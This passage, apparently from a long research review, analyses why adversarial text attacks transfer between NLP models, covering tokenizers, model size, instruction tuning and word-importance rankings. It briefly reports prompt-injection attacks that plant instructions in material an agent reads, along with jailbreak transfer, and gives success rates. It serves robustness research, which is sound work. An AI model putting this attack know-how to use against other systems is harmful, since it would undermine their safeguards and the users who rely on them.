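If the synonym isn't in a word-level model's vocabulary, substituting it is almost the same as deleting the original word, as it was with DeepWordBug's misspellings. If the synonym is in the vocabulary, the model uses whatever it learned about that word in training, which may not be much if the word was rare.

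A model that uses parts of words splits the synonym into fragments it learned from other words, so it doesn't have to discard the synonym. Some fragments may preserve a little of the meaning, and others may suggest something unrelated. A character-based model processes the synonym as a new string of letters. Much of the string stays the same if the synonym shares a stem with the original word. Otherwise, the model has to recognize an unfamiliar spelling.

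The same substitute can therefore erase a piece of evidence for one model and leave part of it in place for another, even if both relied equally on "superb". In that case, tokenization would block the transfer through the substitution effect, and comparing importance rankings wouldn't reveal the cause. Tokenization could also change the rankings themselves, since a model that reads fragments or letters may learn to rely on different features. The transfer gap alone doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

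One example in Yuan and colleagues' paper suggests that the first route is real. It lists the effects of eight substitutes for "Storage" in a news headline. On each of the 12 word-level models shown, five of the eight, including "entrepot" and "repositing", had exactly the same effect as one another. On one character-based model, the effects of the same five ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. This is what one would expect if none of the five was in the word-level models' vocabulary and all of them became the "unknown" token. That would also help explain why attacks transfer so well among word-level models, because a rare synonym would delete the same word for all of them.

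A much larger experiment confirms that the tokenizer, the component that splits the text, affects how a language model responds to altered words. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters each. The models shared an architecture, a mix of training data and starting values, and differed only in their tokenizers. When a Turkish phrase contained a single spacing error, for example, the tokenizers from a multilingual BERT and Llama 3.2 broke it into different fragments, and neither set of fragments matched the original words.

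The researchers then tested the models on simple questions in five languages. Native speakers had altered the questions with typing errors, unusual characters, rephrasings and other realistic changes. The average relative loss of accuracy ranged from 17% to 27%, depending on the tokenizer. ByT5, which reads the individual bytes that encode each character, lost only 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%. Model size had little effect. Models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the same tokenizer lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

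Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size for this kind of robustness. Their conclusion rests largely on one unusual tokenizer, TokenMonster, which had the 17% loss. The other 13 tokenizers had losses between 22% and 27%, a spread hardly wider than the one across sizes. The researchers also didn't search for the most damaging edits or test the same edits on a second model, so their experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure its effect on transfer.

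### What the 63-model study leaves open

Yuan and colleagues illustrate word importance with heatmaps for a single headline, but they didn't measure whether it explains how a model property affects transfer. Their results show that two models with different tokenization share fewer adversarial texts. They don't establish whether this is because the models ranked the words differently, reacted differently to the substitutes, or both.

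Some comparisons also change more than one property. Every model in the grid that reads both words and characters uses ELMo, so replacing a word-level model with one of these changes the tokenization and adds a pretrained network. BERT differs from an LSTM in architecture, tokenization, pretraining and size.

Pretraining might belong in the list of properties as a separate item. The study's highest transfer rate between groups, 67.9%, is between models that use ELMo, even though these include LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and CNNs. They all process text through the same pretrained component and may share its weaknesses.

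The models are also old. Apart from the BERT group, the deepest network has six layers, so the capacities tested cover a tiny part of the range found in language models today.

### Later tests of transfer

No published study appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on large language models. Several later experiments bear on parts of it.

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, varied the size of BERT. They trained a copy of the model under attack on that model's answers, used the copy to find the most influential words in a text, and misspelled them. On AG News, the altered texts fooled BERT-base 47.5% of the time when the copy was the same size and 37.2% when the copy was BERT-large. Against BERT-large, the rate fell from 59.3% with a copy of the same size to 42.7% with a BERT-base copy.

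A size mismatch therefore reduced transfer by 10 to 17 points, more than the 6.6 points for capacity in the 63-model study. But the starting point changed along with size. Same-size copies started from the same kind of published BERT model as the victim, while copies of the other size started from a separately pretrained model. As with ELMo, some of the transfer may have come from a shared starting point.

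Newer experiments with large language models mostly use attacks that add a string of tokens and tune it using the source model's gradients. These attacks test whether models share weaknesses, although they don't rank words. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports attacks built on Qwen3-4B that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads. On Qwen3-4B, they succeeded 61.3% of the time when tuned for one task and 47.5% when tuned to work across tasks. On Qwen3-32B, which is eight times the size, they still succeeded 24.7% and 36.0% of the time, respectively. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time.

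This is consistent with model size having only a small effect, at least for the attack tuned across tasks. The low rates on other families are harder to interpret because those models differ from Qwen in almost every way, including their safety training.

Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other, even between closely related models. In *AnchorRep* (2026), attacks built on Mistral succeeded 72% of the time on NeuralChat, a further-trained version of Mistral, but attacks built on NeuralChat succeeded only 25% of the time on Mistral. The two models have the same basic design and size, so neither can explain the difference. The paper attributes such asymmetries to differences in the targets' robustness. Within model families, transfer was higher between models whose internal representations were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

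The properties' order of importance may depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) describes a controlled comparison of models that detect faked media. Sharing a backbone, the main part of the network, mattered more under one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more under another. If the same is true of text, the order that held for PWWS and the genetic algorithm might not hold for every attack on language models.

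### Size and instruction tuning under direct attack

Most controlled studies of large language models attack each model directly. They show which properties make a model easier to fool, but not whether it shares weaknesses with another model.

Model size has no consistent effect on robustness to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned classifiers from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and attacked them by adding ten tokens to each text. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion. On spam detection, though, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*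 (2026) reports that, among models that score the quality of answers, the three-billion-parameter version was generally more robust than those with one and eight billion.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better on tests of basic language skills, but the gains leveled off before the models had mastered those skills.

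Of these studies, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the attack most similar to word-importance attacks. It uses gradients to find influential words and replaces them with similar ones. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell from 23.0% against the OPT model with 125 million parameters to 15.0% against the one with 13 billion. On shorter reviews, it rose from 15.9% to 18.5% between the same two models.

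The differences between families were far larger. On IMDB, the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time against a T5 model with 770 million parameters and 18.6% against an OPT model with 1.3 billion. Yang and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since T5 uses one network to read the text and another to write the answer, while OPT uses a single network for both. The two families also have different tokenizers and training data, which could also explain the gap. Lowering the numerical precision of the models' weights made almost no difference within either family.

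Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, has had opposite effects in different experiments. On IMDB, Yang and colleagues found that Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned version of T5, was easier to attack at three of five sizes and harder at one. The comparison at the largest size is unclear because the paper prints two different results for T5, one of which is identical to Flan-T5's. In *PromptRobust* (2023), the chat version of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 withstood adversarial prompts better than the version without that tuning.

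Earlier training can also change how often one attack succeeds while barely affecting another. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), an attack called A2T succeeded 25.4% of the time against a BERT classifier. Training the classifier on one of two other datasets first changed the rate to 19.0% or 33.0%, depending on the dataset. TextFooler's success rate on the same classifiers ranged only from 64.1% to 66.7%.

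Flan-T5's instruction tuning included data similar to IMDB reviews. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was easier to fool because this tuning made the influential words easier for an attack to find. They didn't compare the two models' word-importance scores, which would test the idea directly.

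## How word-importance scores compare across language models

A direct way to test the importance explanation is to score the same words on several models and compare the scores. In some studies that have done this, two models' word rankings are almost unrelated, and in others they largely agree. The studies also define importance differently, and most don't use the label-confidence score that word attacks use.

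### Plots of single sentences

In the *TF-Attack* paper, Li and colleagues write that importance scores "differ markedly among victim models" and support this with two plots. The first shows sharp scores from BERT and nearly flat ones from LLaMA for one sentence. The second shows that a CNN and an LSTM also score the same sentence differently. Li and colleagues say the contrast between BERT and LLaMA holds across multiple sentences, but they argue from the plots, not from a measure of agreement over many texts.

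The plot of BERT and LLaMA shows that the models differ in how concentrated their word-importance scores are. It provides little information about how they rank words, because a model with nearly equal scores hardly ranks them.

Li and colleagues reason that attacks fail to transfer because different scores lead an attack to produce very different adversarial texts. This reasoning also has a gap, because one text may fool both models even if an attack on the second model would have produced another text. For example, a review could contain two phrases that both models rely on. If each attack started with a different phrase, both texts might still fool both models.

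Yuan and colleagues' heatmaps for a news headline suggest more agreement between models. Most of their models relied on the same three words, "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while BERT and related models spread importance over more of the text.

BERT's word-importance scores therefore look more concentrated than LLaMA's but more spread out than those of CNNs and LSTMs. The two observations are consistent with BERT falling in between, but each comes from illustrations of very few texts, and LLaMA's even scores could have another cause.

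### How high confidence flattens the scores

When a model is nearly certain of its answer, importance scores measured in probability shrink almost to zero, whichever words the model relies on.

With two classes, a model computes a logit for each, and its probability for the correct label depends only on the margin z, the amount by which the correct label's logit exceeds the other:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

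A model with a margin of 2 gives the correct label a probability of 0.881. If removing a word lowers the margin by one unit, the probability falls to 0.731, so the word's importance score is 0.150. For a model with a margin of 8, the same one-unit loss lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9991, so the score is 0.0006. Removing the word lowers both margins equally, but its score is about 260 times as large on the less confident model.

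The table extends this to three invented words, each of which contributes the same amount to the margin on both models.

| Word | Margin lost when it is removed | Score at a starting margin of 2 | Score at a starting margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0.612 | 0.0064 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.0006 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.0002 |

Importance is more concentrated on the confident model, if concentration means the share of the total that falls on a few words. The first word has 89% of the total on the confident model and 74% on the other. A plot of both columns on the same axis would hide this, because the confident model's scores are so much smaller that they would look like a flat line at zero.

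The words rank in the same order in both columns. This is always true with two classes, because the probability rises whenever the margin does. Rounding can still affect the order, though. In one common 16-bit number format, the values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the third word's score on the confident model would round to zero. In a long review, many words might end up tied at zero.

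High confidence could explain LLaMA's flat plot. The LLaMA classifier labeled almost 97% of the unaltered film reviews correctly, so it was probably very sure of many of them, although high accuracy doesn't guarantee high confidence. Li and colleagues describe their plotted score as a change in confidence, which shrinks when a classifier is already very sure. The original BERT-Attack paper defines the score as a fall in the logit, which doesn't shrink for that reason. Plotting the loss of margin for both models would show how much of the contrast between them remains.

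High confidence could explain both LLaMA's flat word-importance scores and its resistance to adversarial texts built on other models. To change a model's answer, an attack has to reduce a margin of 8 by four times as much as a margin of 2. The flat scores would then occur alongside poor transfer without causing it.

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, measured which words matter in common prompt instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step". They altered one word at a time, by deleting it or replacing it with a synonym or another member of the same category, and scored each word from 0 to 100 based on how often the model's answer changed.

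With that instruction, the top word's score for GPT-4o mini was 28.44 on algebra problems, where the model's accuracy was 68%. The top score was 5.83 on school mathematics problems (92% accuracy) and 3.80 on reasoning tasks from the Big Bench collection (97%). Gohari Sadr and colleagues report correlations stronger than −0.9 between word scores and accuracy, and conclude that instructions matter more on hard tasks.

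That may be right, but a model that is far from changing its answer would also produce low scores for every word. Chance probably also adds to the scores on hard tasks, because the researchers ran the models with some randomness, and an unsure model may give a different answer each time. In one instruction tested on the algebra problems, the top three words scored 30.71, 30.42 and 30.30, which are too close together to rank easily.

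### Studies that find little agreement

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) score a word by how much replacing it with a near-synonym changes a model's output. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they sample many answers to both the original and the altered prompt. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then measure the distance between the two sets of vectors. A word's score is the average distance over its near-synonyms.

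Rauba and colleagues applied this method to seven language models and computed the Spearman correlation between the word rankings of each pair. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44 and averaged about 0.15 over the 21 pairs. They conclude that sensitivity varies substantially from model to model.

The pattern of these correlations gives some reason for doubt. One of the seven models, MagicPrompt, writes prompts for an image generator, and another, SmolLM, has only 135 million parameters. The two highest correlations, 0.44 and 0.43, are between MagicPrompt and two general-purpose models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. The paper gives GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of closer alignment between similar models, but they correlate at 0.14, about average for the table. It would be odd if GPT-3.5 processed prompts more like Mistral-7B (a correlation of 0.38) than like GPT-4.

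The rankings may contain a lot of noise. The prompts that Rauba and colleagues used to compare models included a clinical note of about 50 words. In their analysis, none of the note's five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect on the output. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also fluctuated when they sampled few answers and settled as they sampled more.

Correlations over short texts vary widely by chance in any case. For two unrelated rankings of n words, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is

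1 / √(n − 1)

which is 0.14 for 50 words. If the correlations come from a single prompt of that length, only four of the 21 are more than two standard deviations above zero, and three of those four involve MagicPrompt.

Noise also hides agreement that really exists. A standard approximation is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r(A) × r(B))

where r(A) is the correlation between two separate measurements of model A's ranking and r(B) is the same for model B. If each model's ranking agrees with a repeat of itself at only 0.3, then two models with identical true rankings would show a correlation of about 0.3. A low correlation between models therefore means little until one knows how well each model's ranking agrees with itself.

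*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) includes something close to this check. Malmqvist tested how adjectives in an instruction affect a model's score on multiple-choice questions, using 100 randomly drawn common adjectives and 285 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each question, he tried 200 combinations of the adjectives and recorded whether the model answered correctly. He used the results to estimate each adjective's Shapley value, which is the average change in correctness when the adjective joins a combination of the others.

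The adjective rankings were nearly unrelated across model families. The correlation was 0.123 between phi-3 and Llama-3-70B, and −0.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Only the rankings from o3 and GPT-4o mini, both OpenAI models, were noticeably correlated, at 0.440. Malmqvist takes this as evidence that models from the same developer share sensitivities that other models don't have.

But he also repeated the experiment on 50 science questions from another test, ARC-Challenge, and compared each model's rankings of the adjectives on the two tests. They correlated at 0.002 for phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama-3-70B, and for each model only one adjective was in the top ten on both tests. A model's ranking on one test didn't predict its ranking on the other. Either the important adjectives depend almost entirely on the questions, or the rankings are mostly noise. Either way, the near-zero correlations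 between families aren't evidence that each family has its own stable ranking.

Phi-3's scores, at least, seem likely to be noise. Its ten highest-scoring adjectives account for 13.0% of the total effect on MMLU, compared with 10% if all 100 adjectives mattered equally. Most adjectives drawn at random have nothing to do with answering an exam question, so they may have differed little in importance. The agreement between o3 and GPT-4o mini appears real, since chance would rarely produce a correlation of 0.440 over 100 adjectives.

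Rankings based on the size of a word's effect also miss a difference between those two models. "Academic" improved o3's performance and lowered GPT-4o mini's, while "active" and "plain" did the reverse. A word can have equally large effects on two models but in opposite directions, so an attacker needs to know the direction as well as the size.

### A study that finds substantial agreement

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, report much higher agreement in a paper from October 2026. They measured how strongly each token in a document influences a model's predictions of the tokens that follow. For an earlier token s and a later position t, their main estimate of the influence is the length of a gradient:

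influence of s at t = ‖ ∂ log p(next token at t) / ∂x(s) ‖

Here x(s) is the vector that represents token s inside the model, and the probability is the one the model gives to the actual next token. A large gradient means that a small change to token s would noticeably change the prediction. Averaging over the later positions gives one score per token.

Models with different tokenizers split a document differently, so Maiorca and colleagues gave each character the score of the token that contains it. They then ranked the scores and removed the part of the ranking that a token's position in the document could explain. Without this last step, two models could appear to agree only because both gave more weight to the beginning of a document.

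Across 100 documents and 16 models from six families, the average correlation between two models' word-importance scores was 0.63. A variant of the measure that estimates sensitivity to substitutions also gave 0.63, and one that multiplies the gradient by the token's vector gave 0.48.

The researchers checked that this agreement depended on the text by comparing each model's scores with the average scores of the other models. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.78 when both sets of scores were for the same document, and about 0.03 when they were for different documents.

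Most of the 16 models belong to two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which raises the agreement somewhat. When Maiorca and colleagues left a model's own family out of the average, the correlations fell to between 0.58 and 0.68. These figures still overstate how well two unrelated models agree, because an average of several models is less noisy than a single model. They are nevertheless far above what chance would produce.

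The researchers could include more models by measuring attention, the weights that a transformer uses when it combines information from different tokens. They added up the attention each token receives, weighted by the size of what the token passes on, in 67 models from 38 families, using 850 documents. The average correlation between two models was 0.76. It was also 0.76 between models from different laboratories with different training data and tokenizers, not far below the correlation between retrained copies of one model.

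Attention only approximates influence. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the one model for which Maiorca and colleagues estimated influence more fully, the two correlated at 0.64. But attention alone doesn't produce the shared ranking, since the influence ranking from Mamba, which has no attention, agrees with the other models' average attention at 0.42 to 0.47. The corresponding figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B's influence ranking is 0.50.

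Models with more similar predictions agreed more on which tokens matter. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the rank correlation between the difference in predictions and the agreement in influence was −0.88. During training, the correlation between a small Pythia model's attention ranking and the average of four finished models rose from about zero to 0.84. Most of that rise came early, once the model predicted text better than simple word-pair counts do. These results suggest that models come to agree because they learn the same regularities of language.

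The comparison is also relevant to the suggestion that instruction tuning made Flan-T5's influential words easier for an attack to find. In Maiorca and colleagues' data, a model and its instruction-tuned version rank tokens by attention almost identically (0.97). If the same holds for T5, which they didn't test, tuning probably didn't change which words are influential, though it could have made those words stand out more.

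Models' attention rankings agree less on unusual text. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.41 on generated documents, such as one sentence repeated many times or a string of random letters. Within the Pythia group, agreement was 0.83 on real text and 0.72 when the researchers shuffled the words. Adversarial texts are much closer to ordinary writing than to a random string, so this effect is probably small for them, although attacks that use misspellings or rare synonyms do make the text more unusual.

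### Why the results differ

The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | What the researchers scored | What counted as importance | Correlation between different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauba and colleagues | Words in a prompt | Change in the generated text after a synonym swap | −0.07 to 0.44 |
| Malmqvist | Adjectives added to an instruction | Change in whether the answer was correct | Mostly near 0, with one pair at 0.440 |
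| Maiorca and colleagues | Every token in a long document | Gradient of later next-token predictions | 0.48 to 0.63 on average |

Scoring a word's importance by how much it changes the generated text counts changes to details that don't affect the answer's main point. For example, two models could rely on the same symptom to reach a diagnosis but differ in which words alter the rest of their advice. Their scores would then show low agreement, even though an attack on the diagnosis might transfer well.

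Task scores have the opposite problem, because they record only whether each answer is right or wrong. A word that lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't change the score, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it as much as any word can. Whether a word appears important therefore depends on how close the model was to changing its answer on each question.

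Gradients are far less noisy than sampled answers, and each document in this study is long enough to give a stable correlation. But a word's importance for next-token prediction can differ from its importance for classification. In a film review, a name may strongly influence how a model continues the sentence without affecting whether it rates the review positive, while "superb" could decide the label without helping much to predict the text that follows. A gradient also describes the effect of very small changes to a token's vector, whereas replacing or deleting a word is a large change.

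Some of the agreement is also about which kinds of words matter. Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the shared attention ranking from simple properties of each word, such as grammatical role, length and predictability in context. Their predictions correlated with the real ranking at 0.52. If models agree mainly that one part of speech matters more than another, this is of little help to an attacker, because attacks such as TextFooler already ignore function words. The correlations also cover every word in a document, while an attack changes only a few.

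The most important word also depends on the task. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that for GPT-4o mini, "step-by-step" was the most important word of "Let's think step-by-step" on both sets of mathematics problems, but "think" was the most important on Big Bench. Averaged over the four models, "step-by-step" scored higher than "think" on Big Bench. Comparing top words is a weak test of agreement between models, because the method treats the instruction as only three words, and two random rankings of three words have the same top word a third of the time.

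The same researchers show that agreement depends on the text. To validate their method, they wrote 20 prompts that each contain one decisive word, such as "Say the word green". The method identified that word in 90% of the prompts on GPT-4o mini and in all of them on GPT-3.5, and did similarly well on the other two models. When a single word determines the correct answer, any competent model has to rely on it. Models should therefore agree more on a review with one strongly positive word than on a review that praises a film in ten different ways, because the second review lets each model reach the right answer from different clues.

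The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that models process texts differently, because noise or the choice of task could account for most of them. The high correlations are better measured, but they concern a different task from the one an attack exploits. At least moderate agreement is plausible among classifiers trained on the same labeled reviews, because they have even more in common than general language models do. Confirming this would require computing scores based on label confidence for the same texts on many models. All the models compared are also older than the leading systems of 2026.

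### Ranking and concentration can vary separately

Malmqvist reports concentration separately from ranking, so the two can be compared. He measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all adjectives have equal effects and approaches 1 when a single adjective has all the effect.

| Test | Model | Share of the top ten adjectives | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | phi-3 | 13.0% | 0.084 |
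| ARC-Challenge | phi-3 | 13.1% | 0.089 |
| MMLU | Llama-3-70B | 28.9% | 0.390 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3-70B | 14.2% | 0.127 |

Phi-3's importance scores were almost equally concentrated on the two tests, but its word rankings on them were unrelated, so similar concentration doesn't indicate whether the same words rank highest. Concentration can also vary between tests for the same model. Llama-3-70B's scores were much more concentrated on MMLU than on ARC-Challenge. A plot showing flat scores for LLaMA on film reviews may therefore not describe its behavior on other tasks.

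For both models in the table, the top ten of 100 adjectives account for less than a third of the total effect, and for phi-3 the distribution is nearly flat. These figures don't support Malmqvist's description of the results as a long tail, in which a small group of adjectives accounts for the vast majority of the effect on every model.

The scores also differ in overall size, which is separate from how concentrated they are. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was about ten times as sensitive to the adjectives as the other models. In the plots of BERT and LLaMA, a difference in size could easily look like a difference in concentration.

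Newer models don't consistently spread importance over more words. On Big Bench, Gohari Sadr and colleagues found only one significant word in "Let's think step-by-step" for each of the two OpenAI models, and two or three for the openly available Mixtral and Llama 2. GPT-4o mini, one of the OpenAI models, was the newest of the four. These counts also depend on the models' accuracy, because a word is less likely to have a significant effect when the model nearly always answers correctly.

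If two language models rank words similarly but one spreads importance over more of them, an attack built on the other model should transfer better when it changes more words, continuing down the same ranking. If the models rank words differently, changing more words in the order given by the model the attack was built on would help much less.

### Importance and transfer on the same texts

None of the studies that report these correlations tested whether adversarial texts transfer between the models. Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues tested transfer, but they used importance scores only to illustrate a possible reason for the results. A related paper, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses an illustrative example to argue that attacks on safety-trained models shift the source model's focus away from the words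 that reveal a request's intent, but don't reliably do the same to the target model.

A single example can't show how often failed transfers coincide with differences in importance. Researchers could test this better with several hundred texts that fooled one source model. They would score each text's original words on the target model by loss of margin, so that high confidence doesn't shrink the scores, and then calculate what share of the total importance falls on the words the attack changed. If differences in importance explain poor transfer, the texts with the largest shares should transfer most often.

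Researchers could keep architecture, tokenization and training data the same for every text by using one source model and one target model. They would still have to compare texts with similar numbers of changed words and similar target confidence before the attack, since both affect transfer regardless of how words are ranked by importance. If the link between importance and transfer disappeared in that comparison, the number of changes and the target's confidence would explain transfer better.

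## How importance scores vary between retrained copies and between scoring methods

Two classifiers with the same design and training data can give nearly the same answers and still rank the importance of words in a text differently. The ranking also depends on the formula used to score the words, even for a single classifier. Researchers comparing BERT and LLaMA have to account for both kinds of variation before attributing any disagreement to the models' designs.

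### Retrained copies of one classifier

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in some of their random starting values. They trained one pair for each combination of four models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews, and short biographies to sort by profession). The two copies in each of the 16 pairs agreed on 88% to 98% of their answers.

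For texts on which both copies gave the same answer, the researchers took each copy's top-ranked quarter of the tokens and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets. They scored the tokens in four ways. The plain gradient measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector, and the smoothed gradient averages this over slightly noisy versions of the text. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Malmqvist used for adjectives, by replacing many random combinations of tokens with the "unknown" token.

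They also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which kept the part that processes language but had random values in its final layers.

| Scoring method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the scoring methods fail the test, because two models that behave alike should get the same scores. But the copies agree far more than they would by chance. Two random quarters of a long text overlap by about 0.14, while an overlap of 0.65 means the two sets share about 79% of their tokens.

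Gradient scores may agree for reasons that have little to do with the task, since a classifier with random final layers gives high scores to much the same tokens. SHAP is closer to the deletion scores that attacks use because it also removes words. With SHAP, the trained copies' scores agree much more with each other than with the untrained model's.

These copies probably agree more than fully independent models would, because both started from the same published language model and training adjusted at most its last two layers.

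Agreement also depends on the model and the text. On IMDB reviews, plain gradients gave an overlap of 0.47 for two copies of RoBERTa and 0.78 for two copies of the smaller BERT. In one film-review sentence, two copies of a classifier shared only "at" and "yarn" among their top six tokens, although both classified the review as positive. In another sentence, their top five tokens were identical.

### A replication, and a test on whole sentences

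Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, repeated the test with four trained copies and found less agreement. The overlap between two copies' top quarters of tokens ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, averaging 0.36, so two copies typically shared a little over half of their top tokens. The overlap with an untrained model was 0.16 to 0.27. These figures are for scaled attention, which multiplies the attention a token receives by a gradient, so they don't contradict the higher SHAP figures.

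The researchers also trained the classifier to react less to small changes in its input and to match its attention to its integrated gradients. This raised the overlap between copies to between 0.41 and 0.56, with no change in architecture. Part of the gain may be specific to this score, because the training acts directly on the attention that the score uses.

Importance rankings of whole sentences are often more stable than those of single words. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared the two using SHAP on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. Sentence rankings agreed better between retrained copies in eight of 12 combinations of a model and a dataset. The four exceptions were all on Wikipedia articles, where the task was to recognize a promotional tone. For BERT on IMDB, the two copies ranked exactly the same sentences in the top quarter for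 53% of reviews, but never exactly the same tokens.

Exact matches are more likely when there are only a few sentences to choose from. But the result is also consistent with importance shifting between neighboring words from one copy to the next while the sentence as a whole keeps its importance. Two models could rely on the same passage of a review, yet a word attack could target different words in it for each model.

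The same paper shows that SHAP rankings vary between runs even on one model. The researchers scored each text ten times, with new random combinations of words each time. Their figures imply that, for at least half of the IMDB reviews, the typical overlap between two runs on the same BERT classifier was 0.38 or less. That is lower than the 0.68 between two retrained copies of BERT in the earlier paper. This may be because the earlier test used the same random combinations for both copies, which would have made their sampling errors similar and raised the overlap. Deletion scores don't vary between runs on the same model because they involve no sampling.

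### Why similar words can trade places

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect unstable rankings. They prove that if two models in a class order some pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the scores of the model it describes, a stable ranking is the same for every model in the class, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

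To prove this, suppose one copy of a classifier scores "superb" above "brilliant" and another copy does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one word above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both copies. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one copy's scores.

Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that two such copies exist, which the theorem itself doesn't show. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favors neither, either one is equally likely to rank higher in a retrained copy, so two copies will rank them in opposite orders half the time. The argument concerns a feature's overall importance to a model, so applying it to words in a single text is an analogy.

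Their example from language is "very" and "good", which jointly convey the strength of an opinion. A model can rely more on either word and still get much of the same information. But correlation alone isn't enough to make two features change order in the importance ranking, as their tests on medical measurements show. Across retrained models, two nearly identical tumor measurements changed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and it changed order in only 2%. Since "good" usually conveys more about an opinion than "very" does, two near-synonyms in the same review would probably change order more often.

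For features that are similar but not interchangeable, the paper gives a formula:

chance of reversal = Φ(−gap / σ)

If the difference between two features' scores is normally distributed across retrained copies, the features swap ranks in a fraction Φ(−gap/σ) of copies, where the gap is the average size of the difference, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.05, two words whose scores differ by 0.10 on average swap ranks in about 2% of copies, and two words that differ by only 0.02 swap in about 34%.

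A test on newsgroup posts suggests that instability also affects the most important words, which a word attack targets first, and not only unimportant words with nearly equal scores. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based classifiers and scored the words with SHAP. The full rankings correlated at 0.905 on average, but the top word was unstable in 60% of the posts, and the top three words in 91%.

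### Ten noisy variants and five retrained copies

Caraker and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They made ten variants by adding random noise to its attention weights, then ranked the tokens in ten sentences by the average attention each token received. The rankings from different variants had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.637. Of 59 pairs of adjacent tokens, 88% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. "Extremely" and "poor" changed order in 50% of comparisons.

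These figures overstate how much retraining changes a ranking. When the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT on film-review sentences from five random starting points, the mean correlation was 0.956, and only 14.5% of adjacent pairs passed the same 10% threshold. A pair passes if just one of the five copies orders it differently, so the other 85.5% of pairs kept the same order in all five. Training for three times as long did not change that share.

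According to the paper, the noise was roughly 20 times as large as the changes made by fine-tuning. Caraker and colleagues treat the noisy variants as representing all the models that fit the data about equally well, but a noisy variant may not work as well as the original model.

The test also measured attention rather than deletion scores, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the label. Fine-tuning may change which words determine the label while leaving attention mostly unchanged. Caraker and colleagues call the experiment preliminary evidence rather than an extension of the theorem.

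### Scoring one model in different ways

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared several ways of removing a word on the same BERT classifiers. They also tested a marginalized score, which starts from a mask, as BERT-Attack does, but then lets BERT fill the gap. The score averages the classifier's confidence over BERT's suggestions w, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one:

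M(i) = L(p(y | x)) − L(Σ q(w) · p(y | x with w at position i))

Here q(w) is the probability that BERT assigns to w, and L converts a probability into log-odds. For two classes, log-odds measure the same thing as the margin, so high confidence doesn't shrink the differences between these scores.

Pham and colleagues tested each ranking by removing up to 20% of a text's tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A smaller area means the ranking found more influential words. They ran the test once deleting the tokens and once replacing them with BERT's top suggestions.

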